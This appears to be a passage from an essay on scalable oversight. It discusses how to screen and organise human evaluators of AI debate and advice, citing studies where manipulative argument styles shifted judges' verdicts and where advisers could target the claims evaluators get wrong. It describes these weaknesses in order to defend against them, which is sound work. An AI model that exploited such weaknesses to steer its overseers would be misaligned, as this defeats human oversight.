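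Published experiments mostly screen judges for diligence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) accepted only people with a perfect approval record on Prolific. They tested whether recruits understood the task, gave them a practice round, and paid a bonus for a correct verdict. They also removed 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading too fast.

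The remaining 369 judges each read an AI debate about which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it accused the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge. Still, their checks on diligence didn't produce judges who could ignore style.

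Two results suggest criteria that might screen judges better. Only 30% of judges could identify which side had used the manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. However, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked for the explanations and the guesses about style after the verdict, so judges may have fitted them to a choice they had already made.

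### Testing performance directly

A developer could instead test what candidates do when an adviser argues with them:

1. The candidate marks a claim true or false, rates their confidence, and writes down their reasons, the best objection they know and a reply to it.
2. An AI adviser argues for a randomly assigned answer, and the candidate can question it.
3. The candidate answers again and says which argument mattered most.
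4. The developer counts harmful and beneficial reversals separately, using the sessions where the adviser opposed the candidate.
5. The candidate repeats the test some weeks later on unfamiliar subjects.

The woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim would write in the first step that doctors had dropped the drug, and leave the space for a reply blank. A pharmacologist would mention the randomized trials. The developer shouldn't score these answers at first, because nobody has established that they predict resistance to argument. But after enough candidates have taken the test, the developer could make a comparison that existing experiments lack, between people who gave the same correct answer with the same confidence but for different reasons.

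The final step matters because good judgment may not carry over from one subject to another. Irving and Askell note that expertise often doesn't carry over, though they hope skill in evaluating arguments might.

The claims in a test should also include mistakes that AI systems have actually made. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems may make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers could miss even if the errors are easy to fix.

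An adviser may also steer an evaluator toward questions the evaluator tends to get wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, proposes a form of debate that would tolerate a small share of wrong human judgments, up to a set limit. It points out that people might stay within the limit on ordinary questions but exceed it on those that trained debaters choose. For example, a candidate who misjudges 100 claims out of 10,000 would score about 99% on a random sample, but an adviser that could find those 100 claims might win every time. A test for choosing overseers should therefore let the adviser pick some of the claims.

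A reader of the post asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong judgments on questions with no known answer. One reply was that a developer could sometimes pay a larger, more expert team to spend longer on a sample. A screening test for overseers has the same limitation, since it can only use questions that somebody has already answered reliably.

Such a test also takes a long time. The table lists the estimated number of sessions each of two candidates would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The estimates assume that candidates start with 60% of answers correct, that a session lasts 11 minutes, as it did for Rahman and colleagues, and that a randomly assigned adviser opposes the candidate half the time.

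| Difference between the two candidates | Sessions each with an opposing adviser | Total hours each |
|---|---|---|
| One gives up 60% of correct answers, the other 20% | 33 | 12 |
| One gives up 60%, the other 40% | 157 | 58 |
| One gives up 30%, the other 20% | 484 | 178 |
| Discernment of 17 points and 33 points, as in the mainstream and skeptical groups | 528 | 194 |

A test of a day or two can therefore weed out people who give in to almost anything, but it can't rank the good candidates. Some mediocre candidates will also do well by luck. A person who gives up 40% of correct answers in the long run has about a 5% chance of giving up 4 or fewer of 20 in a short test. If 50 such people apply, about two or three will seem to give in half as often as they really do, which is another reason to test candidates again.

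Using written arguments that take three minutes to read would cut the hours by almost three-quarters, but it would lose a live adviser's ability to concentrate on a candidate's weakest reason.

### Specialists

A specialist is more likely to know the particular fact that refutes a false argument. When the suggested score was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment were right more than twice as often as beginners, though still less than half the time. That gain may be worth a specialist's fee where errors are dangerous.

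Credentials don't replace the test, however. Irving and Askell cite evidence that experts in politics may forecast worse than non-experts. Specialists are also scarce. A cardiologist who reviews an answer about blood disorders may have little more to rely on than any other doctor.

AI evaluators depend on knowledge in a similar way. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) tested whether AI judges could spot solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut instead of the reasoning a problem is meant to test. The judges tended to miss shortcuts in problems they couldn't solve themselves. They also differed in how readily they flagged solutions. Of the same 300 solutions, judges from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. A developer who counted only the faults each model caught could mistake GPT-5.2's tendency to flag more solutions for greater skill.

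### Panels of mixed views

Panels let a developer use contrarians without relying on them alone, but a majority vote helps only if most members are more likely to be right than wrong. When the adviser is wrong, a majority of three mainstream judges who are each right 29% of the time would be right only 20% of the time, if their errors were independent. Under the same assumption, a majority of three skeptics would be right 45% of the time, slightly less often than one skeptic alone.

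To catch errors, a developer could instead send an answer for further review whenever any judge on the panel rejects it. The table applies this rule to pairs of judges, again assuming they err independently.

| Pair | Wrong answers that at least one rejects | Correct answers that at least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Two mainstream judges | 49% | 26% |
| One of each | 62% | 30% |
| Two skeptics | 72% | 33% |

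The mixed pair falls between the other two, so mixing opinions has no advantage in itself. It would help if people with the same views were more likely to miss the same errors than people with different views. That is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues' published counts can't confirm it, because they don't show which judges failed on which claims.

AI judges share errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in panels of copies of one model had correlations as high as 0.97, where 1 would mean that the copies always fail together. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost.

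Discussion can make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges deliberate after reading a debate. In three-member panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief accepted the right answer 17.7% of the time. When the verdict had to be unanimous, the accuracy of panels in which most members held the correct belief fell from 93% to 82%. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from five different models from 58% to 64%. These judges also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause.

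Discussion did not make human panels more accurate in the same research. Judges were right 63% of the time after reading a debate and 62% after discussing it in small groups. Majority votes without discussion were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Individual judges averaged 61.3% after the debates, so most of the improvement over their initial answers came from the debates rather than from voting. The advantage of weighting could be luck, since the results came from only about 72 groups. Still, asking for verdicts before any discussion requires no extra work and protects a member who is right but outnumbered.

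### Letting evaluators defer

An evaluator who can't answer an argument doesn't have to accept or reject it on the spot. Irving and Askell describe inaction as a usually safe fallback, since a developer can delay a decision and gather more information. Hardwig would also advise taking the argument to an expert.

Judges could defer whenever their confidence is low. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of verdicts remained. Of every 100 cases, this rule would settle 28, 7 of them wrongly, and defer the other 72. The judges would have been right about 56% of those 72.

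Those judges had heard both sides. Confidence is a worse guide when judges hear from only one adviser, and a change of mind may be a better warning sign. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, mainstream judges who switched answers were right 40% of the time afterwards, compared with 66% for those who kept their first answer. For skeptics, the figures were 57% and 68%.

A developer could record each evaluator's answer before the AI system presents its argument, and send the case to a second reviewer if the answer changes. Rahman and colleagues didn't test this rule, but their counts show what effect it would have had.

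| | Mainstream judges | Skeptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI answers accepted, if the final verdict counts | 71% | 53% |
| Wrong AI answers accepted, if changed verdicts go to a second reviewer | 33% | 31% |
| Correct AI answers sent to the second reviewer | 34% | 35% |

The rule would more than halve the number of falsehoods that mainstream judges let through. It would also almost eliminate the skeptics' advantage, so a company with this rule would gain little by hiring contrarians.

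The rule wouldn't catch errors that the evaluator and the AI system shared from the start, which account for all the wrong answers still accepted. It would also send about a third of the system's correct answers for a second look, and some evaluators might stop admitting that they had changed their minds if doing so made extra work. Most importantly, the second reviewer must be harder to mislead than the first, because many of the errors will still get through if that person has no better reply to the same argument. The developer should therefore save its specialists for these cases and give them the evaluator's original reasons along with the AI system's argument.
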